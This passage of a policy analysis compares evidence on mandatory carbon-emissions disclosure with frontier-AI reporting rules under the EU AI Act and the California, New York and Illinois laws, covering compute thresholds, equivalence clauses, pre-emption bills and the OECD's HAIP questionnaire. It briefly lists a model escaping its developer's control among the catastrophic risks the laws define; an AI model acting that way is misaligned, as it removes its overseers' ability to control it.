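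The researchers used the trading system's records, which outside verifiers had checked in the same way before and after 2013. But 24 companies is a small group, and the same law also introduced reporting on diversity and human rights. A 2020 draft of the paper by Downar and colleagues estimated a larger reduction, of 14–18%, and found that production costs rose by 9%. The published version reports the smaller reduction and no significant change in costs or profit margins.

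Tomar's American sites seem to have cut emissions by producing more cleanly, rather than by producing less or moving work abroad. The reductions were concentrated in industries that can't easily move, such as cement. Emissions per unit of output fell by roughly 7%, though that estimate became less certain with a fuller set of controls. American companies in the programme also increased their investment by 2.5% of assets relative to Canadian ones, which suggests they bought or upgraded equipment.

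### Comparing a factory with its rivals

Tomar's explanation is that managers used the published figures to compare their own sites with competitors'. A cement plant's manager often has a rough idea of how much a local rival produces. Once the rival's emissions are public, the manager can divide them by that output to work out whether the rival burns less fuel per tonne of cement. The EPA often published data for individual boilers and furnaces, so the manager could also see what equipment the rival used.

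The timing of publication provides the best test of this idea. The EPA published its 2010 figures at the start of 2012, when the 2011 figures were not yet public. Sites that were more carbon-intensive than their local rivals in the 2010 figures made larger cuts in 2012. The 2011 figures didn't predict those cuts, even though they were more recent. If inefficient sites had been catching up on their own, the 2011 figures should have predicted the cuts better.

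Three other patterns support the same conclusion. The spread of emissions within American industries shrank by 20–31%. Sites whose owners often looked up other companies' financial filings cut emissions by about 7% more than the rest. Sites also gradually adopted more of the processes that their low-carbon rivals used. The second pattern is weaker evidence because companies chose how closely to watch their rivals, and the third because Tomar had no Canadian data on processes.

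Measuring emissions was apparently not enough to make American sites reduce them. Tomar found no significant reduction when sites first reported their figures privately to the EPA, though this result depends on statistical estimates of earlier emissions, for which there were no public figures. Managers' fear of new laws also seems to have contributed to the cuts, which were about 5% larger at sites in states whose senators voted for more climate legislation.

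### Emissions that moved elsewhere

Companies can improve a published figure by moving the problem somewhere that doesn't have to report. Yang and colleagues found signs of this at companies that owned power plants both inside and outside the American programme. Emissions per unit of electricity rose by between 25% and 56% at the plants that didn't have to report, and they found no overall fall for the companies. In the later version of the paper, in the *Journal of Accounting, Auditing & Finance*, Yang and colleagues still conclude that companies reallocated emissions strategically.

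It's hard to see how the small plants could have cancelled out the savings at the large ones, though. Suppose a company has one plant that emits 1,000,000 tonnes a year and a small one that emits 15,000. If both keep generating the same amount of electricity, a 7% cut at the first and a 56% rise at the second would give:

1,000,000 × 0.07 = 70,000 tonnes saved

15,000 × 0.56 = 8,400 tonnes added

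The company couldn't move much production to the small plant either, because the plant would have to report once its emissions passed 25,000 tonnes. The largest plants may have made smaller cuts than the average plant, or the company-level test may have been too weak to detect a fall. In 93% of the test's observations, the company owned at least one reporting plant, which left few observations of companies without one for comparison.

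Another study of the American programme, by Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues, also found less improvement for whole companies than for sites. They found that companies covered by the programme reduced their emissions relative to their activity but not their total emissions. A growing company can emit less per unit of activity and still emit more in total.

The British rule gave companies less reason to shuffle emissions between their own sites, because it asked for a company-wide total. They could still move emissions to suppliers or, since the study used only European records, to sites outside Europe that it couldn't see. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* cites a CDP estimate that supply-chain (Scope 3) emissions are on average 11.4 times as large as Scopes 1 and 2 combined. For a company with that average ratio, an 8% cut in Scopes 1 and 2 would reduce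 the whole footprint by less than 1%:

8 ÷ (100 + 1,140) ≈ 0.6%

Recent studies differ on how much this matters. Using a theoretical model, Mahieux, Sapra and Zhang (*Measuring Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, 2025) find a case for mandatory disclosure but also show that emissions can leak between jurisdictions when their rules differ. Tan, Luo and Su (*Mandatory GHG Disclosure and Corporate Emissions*, a 2026 conference paper) study many countries and find that mandates reduced Scope 3 emissions as well as Scopes 1 and 2. They conclude that companies were not simply offloading emissions onto suppliers. Scope 3 figures are often rough estimates, so that result is less secure than one based on direct emissions.

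### Costs and unintended effects

Disclosure rules can also change company behaviour in ways regulators didn't want. *Public Input on Climate Change Disclosures* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2021), a review of research on mandatory sustainability reporting sent to the SEC, warns that some companies may avoid reporting on controversial activities by giving them up or leaving a market altogether. A mining company might sell its most dangerous mine to a private owner that publishes nothing, which would improve the seller's report without making the miners safer.

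Companies can also meet disclosure requirements with vague text. In their review, Christensen and colleagues cite SASB's finding that about half of the companies registered with the SEC gave fairly generic sustainability information in their filings. Such text costs money to write and check but gives readers little to act on. Christensen and colleagues call parts of their analysis speculative, and they treat many of these costs as possibilities because researchers had few broad mandates to study in 2021.

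The costs of emissions reporting are unclear. Downar and colleagues found no significant effect on British companies' margins, while Yang and colleagues found that profitability fell more at American power companies with reporting plants than at those without. Yang and colleagues don't claim that the reporting programme caused the difference, and their comparison group was again small.

### What regulators learned

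The EPA's programme was meant mainly to help the government design future climate policy, such as a carbon tax or limits on emissions. It gives officials figures from individual sites that they would otherwise have to estimate. *Beyond Climate Policy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of a tax credit for clean hydrogen. The government had decided to let producers use their own suppliers' methane leakage instead of a national average, so producers with cleaner gas could claim more. This approach depends on company-level data.

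In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end greenhouse gas reporting for most industries, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Administration Attempt to Eliminate Carbon Emissions Reporting Could Backfire*. Barrett, Sankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Trends and Accountability in EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data*, estimate that the proposal would end or severely delay data collection from more than 8,000 sites. They warn that this would make it hard to identify the companies most responsible for American emissions.

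Tomar's results suggest that reports do less to change behaviour when the public never sees them, though regulators can still learn a great deal from them. Under the EU's AI Act, serious-incident reports go to authorities, who could use them to spot a pattern of failures across hospitals, for example. But a developer wouldn't face the public comparison that seems to have influenced factory managers.

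### Does disclosure replace regulation?

Critics of disclosure argue that governments use it as a substitute for limits on harm. Christensen and colleagues suspect that reporting is popular partly because people see it as less intrusive than regulation, and note that calling for transparency is often politically convenient. A legislator can vote for a reporting law and claim to have acted on climate change while factories remain free to emit as much as before. The American programme seems to fit this account, because officials designed it to prepare for binding limits and none were in force by 2021.

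The history is less clear than that. Tomar notes that support for carbon pricing collapsed while the EPA was setting up the programme, and gives reasons such as high unemployment, lobbying by large emitters and the Senate's refusal to vote on a climate bill. None of these has much to do with reporting. Disclosure may have survived because it was the cheaper policy, without making carbon pricing less likely.

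Defenders can also argue that disclosure and regulation strengthen each other. The British companies were already paying for their emissions under the EU's trading system when the disclosure rule appeared to produce a further cut. In the US, sites reacted more where their senators favoured climate laws, so disclosure may work partly because companies expect regulation to follow. *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel-fired power plants* (Muller, 2024) describes disclosure laws as an often overlooked policy tool, alongside emission standards, trading schemes and taxes. Regulators also need to know who emits what before they can set a fair limit. The EPA proposed ending reporting around the time it proposed withdrawing its finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, which suggests that opponents of regulation don't see emissions data as a harmless substitute for regulation.

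None of these studies tests whether passing a disclosure law makes a later limit less likely, so the objection remains open. The size of the effects gives the critics some support, because a cut of 7–8%, though worth having, is much smaller than most governments' climate targets require.

### Can a written risk report do the same?

The strongest results all concern emissions, a physical quantity that companies calculate by set methods and can reduce by changing fuels or equipment. Most of a sustainability report, and nearly all of an AI developer's safety framework, is text. Downar and colleagues draw on Hombach and Sellhorn's (2019) list of conditions under which a reporting rule should change the thing that companies report on. The table applies these conditions to emissions and to a written account of how a company manages risk.

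| Condition | Emissions from a site | Written account of risk management |
|---|---|---|
| Rules are precise and companies have to follow them | Officials specify or approve methods | Companies often choose their own terms and measures |
| The public learns something new, or can find it more easily | Readers get a figure for each site or company | Readers may get a list of committees and policies |
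| The information could affect the company's value | Carbon prices and customers' views may affect profits | Depends on the risk, and on who would bear the harm |
| Managers can improve the result and have a reason to | They can switch fuel or replace a boiler | They can reduce the risk, or just improve the wording |

The last row may be the most important. A factory usually has to emit less, or move its emissions somewhere else, to report lower emissions, but a company can describe its risk management more impressively without changing it. The annual reports that Bingler and her co-authors studied fit this worry, since most of the added text was about governance and risk management.

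There is some evidence that broader reports can also change behaviour. Krueger and colleagues cite research on the EU's earlier directive on non-financial reporting, which covered many topics and left companies much freedom over how to report. The research found that companies increased their social and environmental activities, starting before the directive applied. Downar and colleagues describe a study of China in which air and water pollution fell in cities with companies that had to publish social responsibility reports. Those companies' profits also appeared to fall. But local people can see and smell a polluted river, so they may have put more pressure on companies than readers of a report on a distant or unlikely risk would.

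Tomar's mechanism doesn't strictly require numbers. An engineer can act on a description of the furnace a cleaner rival uses. AI developers could learn from one another in the same way if model reports explained how a safeguard works and how often it failed in a given test, but not if the reports only said that the developer takes safety seriously.

Comparison could also lead AI developers to do less safety testing. A factory manager who discovers that a rival burns less fuel may be able to save money by copying it. An AI developer that discovers that a competitor tests its models for only two weeks before release could save money by cutting its own tests from six weeks to two. We can't tell from the emissions studies how often that would happen, because lower emissions often come with lower fuel bills, while more safety testing usually takes a developer more time.

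## What must AI developers disclose, and how do the rules differ?

In early December 2026, the developers of the most capable AI models had to report on their risks under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. Similar laws in New York and Illinois start on 1 January 2027. The three states ask for nearly the same documents, so a developer can reuse most of its work. The EU covers more models, asks for more detail and has developers send most of it to officials instead of the public.

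### Four laws side by side

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. It adds duties for models that pose "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. A Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. Companies can sign it or show compliance in another suitable way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

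California's legislators took key parts of SB 53 from an expert group's report, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York first passed a different bill, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 while complaining that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed amendments in March 2026 that aligned the act with California's law. Illinois followed the same model in SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July.

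The states may have agreed easily because they asked companies for little that was new. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act, with its Code of Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 315 |
| Developers covered | All providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risk (presumed above 10²⁵ operations) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | As in California | As in California |
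| Documents due | Model documentation and a copyright policy. For systemic risk, also a safety framework, model reports and incident reports | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | As in California, plus a statement of ownership every two years | As in California, plus a yearly statement of ownership and a yearly independent audit |
| Main readers | The Commission's AI Office and companies that build on the model | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | The public and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The public, the emergency management agency and the attorney general |
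| Highest main penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million each | As in New York |
| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audit |

The state laws share most of their wording (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025; the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*; the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). All three require a large developer's safety framework to cover the same ten subjects, such as how the developer sets danger thresholds and protects unreleased models from theft. They also let a developer put the required information in a longer system card, so one card can serve all three states. Illinois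 also requires the risk summaries in a format that software can read.

In *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the law firm Morrison Foerster calls the frameworks that California and New York require identical. But California asks a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, so New York might object to a vague framework that California accepts. New York's office can also write its own rules and add reporting requirements, so the two states' requirements could diverge over time.

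From 2027, Illinois requires a large developer's model reports to summarise the risk assessments it made under its safety framework, but it doesn't require the framework itself until 2028. Developers that already have a framework for California can use that.

### Public reports and confidential ones

In the three states, a developer publishes its safety framework and model reports on its website. Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use go to state officials, and the public can't obtain them through freedom-of-information requests. Under the EU's Code, a developer gives the AI Office its full safety framework within five business days of confirming it, and a detailed model report before release. It publishes summaries only when necessary to reduce risks.

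An AI developer can study the documents a competitor publishes under California law, as Tomar's factory managers studied their rivals' emissions, but it may never see the more detailed reports the competitor sends to the AI Office. The AI Office can compare all the reports it receives, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls.

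The penalties also differ greatly. A developer with €20 billion in worldwide turnover could face an EU fine of up to €600 million:

€20 billion × 3% = €600 million

California could ask a court for at most $1 million per violation. A developer might break several rules at once, but reaching a similar sum would take hundreds of violations.

The state penalties do apply when a large developer breaks its own safety framework. A company that promises to have outsiders test every model for six weeks, and then releases one after two, could have to pay. This gives the framework more force than an ordinary company policy, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices because they hold much of the expertise. The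 report lists the amount of detail in safety frameworks among the choices California faces. If officials accept general statements, the frameworks could resemble the annual reports in which companies described their climate committees at length but said little about their targets.

### Which harms count

The state laws cover "catastrophic risk" instead of using either of the materiality tests from sustainability reporting. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

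The state laws don't count a fall in share prices as property damage. If a model's failure cut its developer's market value by $2 billion and did no other harm, investors would consider it material, but the laws would not treat it as catastrophic. The definition also leaves out smaller harms that add up. Forty separate cyberattacks that each cost a hospital $30 million would cause $1.2 billion of damage, but none would pass the limit alone.

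The AI Act defines systemic risk more broadly than the states define catastrophic risk, including serious effects on public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A developer that assessed the EU's list of risks would probably cover most of what the states require, much as a company that reports under the ESRS covers most of what the ISSB requires, but one that assessed only the states' catastrophic risks would have more to do for the EU.

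### The size of the model and the size of the company

Lawmakers needed a simple way to pick out the most capable models, and they chose the amount of computing power used in training. They measure it in operations, which are single calculations such as one multiplication. The states set the line at 10²⁶ operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A cluster of 10,000 chips that each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 116 days to get there:

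10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets its threshold at 10²⁵, which the same cluster would reach in less than 12 days. Unlike the states' threshold, which is fixed, the Act's creates a presumption of systemic risk. A developer above it can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk, and the Commission can decide that a model below it does.

The states have a second threshold, for revenue. A "large frontier developer" is one that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers need a safety framework and risk summaries. A developer with less revenue that trains a model above the compute threshold must publish basic facts such as its release date and intended uses, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements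 about catastrophic risk.

The clauses that set the main penalties mention only large developers. A start-up could raise $5 billion from investors, train a model above the compute threshold and earn $100 million in its first year. SB 53 would require it to report a serious incident but sets no fine if it doesn't.

### What goes into the compute total

All three states count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good answers) or other material changes. A developer therefore can't restart the count by changing an old model.

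The AI Act's introductory text also counts the computing power used to generate artificial training data, which the state definitions don't mention. If a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training run, 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning and 3 × 10²⁵ for an older model to write practice problems for the new one, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ with the practice problems counted and 9 × 10²⁵ without them.

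Without the practice problems: 7 × 10²⁵ + 2 × 10²⁵ = 9 × 10²⁵

With the practice problems: 9 × 10²⁵ + 3 × 10²⁵ = 1.2 × 10²⁶

The model is well above the EU's threshold either way. In the US, the developer could argue that it has no frontier model, and a state might disagree.

### Capable models below the line

Some of the most capable models may fall below the states' threshold. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and can see the actual figures.

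If those totals include reinforcement learning, as the state laws require, most of the year's Claude models were not legally frontier models. In that case, SB 53 required no model or incident reports for them, although California encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models. Anthropic still needs a safety framework if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but the framework has to cover only models above the threshold. A developer can voluntarily publish more, but the state can't fine it for stopping.

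Many of these models could still exceed the EU's threshold. For example, a model that used 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be at half the states' threshold but five times the EU's.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts estimated only a few models exceeded 10²⁶ operations, and it expected other major developers to cross that threshold soon. It also warned that better methods could produce more capable and riskier models below the threshold. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. If such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations today would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ in two years and fall below the states' threshold.

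The American emissions programme also has a threshold, but it is set in tonnes of emissions, the harm the programme measures. Computing power is only a rough sign of danger, and developers have commercial reasons to use less of it for the same result. An efficient developer could therefore disclose less than a less efficient rival whose model is no more dangerous.

Computing power has a practical advantage, though, because a developer can estimate it before training begins but can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider this when it reviews the definitions, by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The department must also consider whether outsiders can verify which companies are covered. They would struggle to do so at present, since public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have typically been too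 high, according to Kaplan.

One alternative is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed it as one basis for limits that developers could adopt together. Kaplan points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A legal threshold based on loss alone would miss abilities added at that stage. California could instead lower its threshold to 10²⁵, but it would then collect reports on more models that are no longer at the frontier.

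The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature would have to pass them. New York and Illinois have written the same threshold into their own laws. If California alone changed its definition, a developer might have to report on a model in one state but not in the others.

### When a federal report could satisfy a state

The three state laws contain equivalence clauses, which let a developer follow a federal rule in place of some state requirements. Suppose a federal agency required developers to report serious AI incidents. In California, the clause would work like this:

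1. The Office of Emergency Services decides whether the federal rule is substantially equivalent to California's own incident-reporting rule, or stricter. It must also be a rule meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. If it qualifies, the office may adopt a regulation that designates it.
2. A developer declares to the office that it will follow the federal rule.
3. California treats the developer as complying with its incident-reporting rules as long as it meets the federal one. The federal rule doesn't have to require any report to California.
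4. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also breaks California's law. The state can then seek a penalty from a large developer, even if the federal government takes no action.

The office can designate guidance as well as laws and regulations. If a developer chooses to follow designated federal guidance, California can therefore penalise it for falling short, even though the guidance is otherwise voluntary.

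New York's clause is almost the same, but it requires developers to send the state copies of their federal incident reports when they file them. California has no similar requirement, so it could fail to learn about incidents that developers report only to the federal government, unless federal officials share them.

A federal rule might also qualify in one state but not another. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, and the other two states give them 72 hours, so a federal deadline of ten days could satisfy California but probably not New York.

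Illinois, California and New York each let a federal rule replace some of their own requirements. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), the Illinois clause covers safety frameworks and independent audits as well as incident reports, while the California and New York clauses cover only incident reports. But the firm's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois accepts a federal rule only if it requires independent audits. A federal rule on incident reports alone could therefore replace the state rule in California and New York but not in Illinois.

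Nobody has used these clauses yet, as far as the public record shows. On 1 September 2026, Morrison Foerster still described designation as a future possibility, and Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law for a state to designate. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect.

The clauses don't cover the EU's rules or those of other states. A separate 2026 bill in the Illinois General Assembly would go further, accepting a developer's safety protocol if the developer agreed to follow the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice. SB 315 has no such provision.

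The EU is developing a form of equivalence within its own law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) provides for the Commission to relax AI Act requirements for certain high-risk products where other EU product laws protect people just as well. That wouldn't help an American developer with a report written for California. The developer could still use the evidence behind that report to show the AI Office that it complies, but the AI Office wouldn't have to accept the report itself.

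### Bills that would override the states

A federal law can override state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. Congress can say so expressly, or courts can infer it when state and federal rules conflict. Morrison Foerster thinks the equivalence clauses make inferred pre-emption less likely, because they give states a way to remove a conflict without changing their laws. The clauses offer no protection if Congress expressly overrides the state laws.

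Several proposals in 2026 would do something close to that. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft House bill, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports. That phrase would probably cover SB 53 and similar laws, though a state might argue that a report published when a model is released concerns the model's sale, not its development.

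The draft would also require two audits a year of the leading developers, while Illinois requires one. But Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and Roll Call quotes a safety group that thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), followed in July. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, describes it as potentially the first comprehensive national framework for overseeing frontier AI. By September, Senate negotiators were working on their own draft. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would give AI companies a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm), let the government block unsafe models, and override state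 AI laws.

None of these proposals seems to have become law by early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, written after the Democrats' gains in the November midterms, Smith (2026) still describes a federal standard as something that could come and expects the patchwork of state laws to continue.

Supporters of pre-emption argue that one national rule would spare companies from having to follow many state ones. Only three states have laws on frontier models, and those laws are similar, so a national rule would save companies little work on this kind of report today. It would save more if New York's office added requirements, or if more states passed laws with different thresholds. A federal law could also add safeguards that most states lack, such as audits or the power to block a release.

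The main risk to continued disclosure is that a federal rule replaces the state laws and regulators then scrap the federal rule, as the SEC has proposed to do with its climate rule. Under an equivalence clause, California would have to withdraw its designation of a federal AI rule that no longer met the conditions, and developers would again have to report incidents under the state's own rule. Without a similar fallback in a pre-emption law, a developer could end up with no duty to report incidents to any American authority.

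## Can frontier AI safety reports be made comparable?

The EU and the three American states all expect developers of the most capable models to write safety frameworks and model reports. They mostly let developers decide how to measure danger, so two reports can satisfy the same law and still contain figures that readers can't compare.

### What the two documents contain

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 cover many of the same topics for a safety framework, but the Code is more detailed.

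| Part of the framework | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, plus any other systemic risks the developer identifies | Catastrophic risks |
| Danger levels | Risk tiers that the developer defines and justifies, and an estimate of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far | Thresholds that the developer defines |
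| Safeguards | The measures the developer will need at each tier | How the developer applies safeguards, and how it reviews them before release or extensive internal use |
| Outsiders | Whether and how outside bodies influence decisions to go ahead | How the developer uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards |
| Responsibility | Who holds each of four roles | Internal governance practices |
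| Changes | How the developer updates the framework | What triggers an update |

The four roles are risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), developers must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. Readers could use the report's detailed checklist to compare how two developers divide responsibility, though they would learn little about how dangerous either developer's models are.

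Under SB 53, a large developer's model report gives basic facts about the model and summarizes the catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Under the Code, a developer must also explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. Its report includes random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from its tests, so that the AI Office can judge the results for itself.

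### Following cyber risk through two reports

To compare what two model reports conclude about cyberattacks, a reader needs to know each developer's threshold, the test it ran, how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities, and how it got from the result to its conclusion.

By July 2026, OpenAI had set thresholds based on a model's ability and Google DeepMind had set them based on expected harm, so the same test result could lead the two developers to opposite conclusions.

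Developers also use different tests. A developer might give its model puzzles with a hidden password to find, known flaws in real software, or a simulated company network to break into. A network with nobody defending it is easier to attack than one with a security team, so "the model took over the network" can describe different levels of skill.

Differences in testing effort are easier to overlook. Suppose that Alder and Birch, the two imaginary developers with equally skilled models, now agree on the threshold and the test. They will call a model dangerous if it solves at least half of 40 hacking tasks. Each model has a 20% chance of solving a task on any single attempt. Alder allows one attempt per task, while Birch allows ten and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds.

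Alder: 20% of 40 tasks = 8 tasks solved

Birch: 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% of 40 tasks ≈ 36 tasks solved

Alder reports that its model is below the threshold, while Birch reports that its model is far above it. The calculation assumes that all tasks are equally hard and that a failed attempt doesn't affect the next one. In practice, a model may fail some tasks however often it tries, so the gap would usually be smaller. More time, better tools or a larger computing budget can have a similar effect.

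Birch's result is the more useful warning, because a real attacker can try more than once. But Birch looks worse in a ranking because it tested more thoroughly. The Code expects developers to draw out a model's abilities about as well as a capable attacker could, but it sets no common number of attempts. SB 53 has no rule on testing effort. A common threshold would therefore make cyber results comparable only if developers also disclosed their testing effort or agreed on a fixed amount.

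### The G7's public questionnaire

The HAIP reporting framework is the main attempt so far to get AI developers in different countries to answer the same questions in public. It grew out of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which began in May 2023 and produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 recommended actions. The OECD built the questionnaire at the G7's request, tested it in 2024 and launched it in February 2025.

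Companies answer questions under seven themes. The examples below paraphrase the 2025 version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*.

| Theme | Example of a 2025 question |
|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | How do you test whether a model is fit to move beyond development? |
| Risk management and information security | How do you protect unreleased models from theft? |
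| Transparency reporting | Do you publish clear reports on what your systems can and cannot do? |
| Governance and incident management | Do you share information about incidents? |
| Content authentication and provenance | Do you label or watermark AI-generated content? |
| Research and investment | What research do you support to reduce social and environmental risks? |
| Human and global interests | Do you support education about AI? |

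Organisations published 25 reports in 2025, and the OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed 20 of them. The OECD (2025) found that larger technology firms had more advanced ways of assessing risks to society as a whole, and that few companies beyond some large firms used technical tools such as watermarks. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* found that developers of highly capable models had set thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Several participants found the exercise useful internally, because technical, legal and executive staff had to work out the answers together.

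These findings summarise what organisations wrote about themselves, and readers had trouble comparing the answers. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 24 reports published by late November 2025, which ran from nine to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, which put AI systems to use. A third of the reports linked heavily to other documents, which can change after a report comes out.

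Companies under the most public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail and pointed readers to their system cards and policies. Most organisations also didn't clearly separate current practices from planned ones. They described safety tests but rarely gave figures such as error rates, so readers couldn't tell how well the tests or safeguards worked.

Bogen and her co-authors blame the questions for part of this. Many covered whether a company did something, but not what it did. For example, the 2025 form asked whether organisations used metrics to evaluate risk "and if yes, with what caveats". It didn't ask which metrics they used or what results they got, so a developer could answer fully without giving any numbers.

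### Tick-boxes and the second round

The OECD launched version 2.0 in May 2026. *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide for companies from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, explains that the new version keeps the seven themes but changes some questions and adds multiple-choice answers. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with space for a description. The new version also separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so each can concentrate on the questions that fit its role. This addresses one of the main complaints about the first round.

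Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September 2026, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. The tick-boxes let readers count how many organisations report a practice. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December, gives such counts for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. Of the 31 organisations, 26 built or used agents. Twenty of those 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks, and eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent could reach.

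Counts like these are an improvement, because they would have been hard to produce from the free-text answers of 2025. But they give the same weight to very different organisations. The 31 include OpenAI, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea. The eight that assess whole systems include a business with fewer than ten employees, which may need only a short checklist, while a frontier developer would need months of testing. The ticks behind these counts also don't show whether an assessment found anything.

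### Which developers took part

The OECD's register of reports runs to November 2026 and shows how many of the leading developers have taken part.

| Developer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Apparently |
| Amazon | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Meta, Mistral AI, xAI | No | No |

Amazon and Mistral AI were among more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use the new version, according to the OECD (2026). Organisations can report at any time, so both may still report. Only organisations based in OECD member countries or in other countries that have joined its AI work can take part, which appears to exclude Chinese developers.

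The rules call for a new report every year. An organisation that misses a year may lose its place on the OECD's list of participants, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. That penalty is mild compared with a fine under SB 53, and it can't affect developers that never joined. Those developers are the larger problem for anyone comparing the field, because a better questionnaire would give readers no information about them.

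### Matching the questionnaire to EU rules

In June 2026, the French AI safety centre CeSIA compared HAIP 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice. It found that 80% of the questions concern matters that the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those questions align strongly or partly with the rules, according to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*. As a share of all the questions, that is:

0.80 × 0.58 ≈ 0.46, or 46%

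Of every 100 questions, about 46 have a strong or partial match in the EU rules, another 34 have a weaker match on a topic the rules cover, and 20 fall outside the rules. Because the 46 include partial matches, a company could probably answer fewer than that by copying from its EU documents.

The crosswalk still saves work, because a developer that has already described its testing to the AI Office can reuse the evidence in its HAIP report. It helps less in the other direction. Under the OECD's rules, taking part in HAIP reporting does not count as complying with another framework, so a company that starts with the questionnaire would still have to produce the detailed test results that the Code requires.

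CeSIA's percentages show how well questions match, but not whether different developers' answers are comparable. Suppose Alder and Birch each use their own cyber test results in both their EU and HAIP reports. This saves each company some work, and its two reports agree. But Alder's results still come from one attempt per task and Birch's from ten, so the gap between them is equally misleading in both sets of reports. The crosswalk between the ISSB and European standards had a similar limit, because it matched climate disclosures without making companies use one method to calculate emissions.

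### The missing unit

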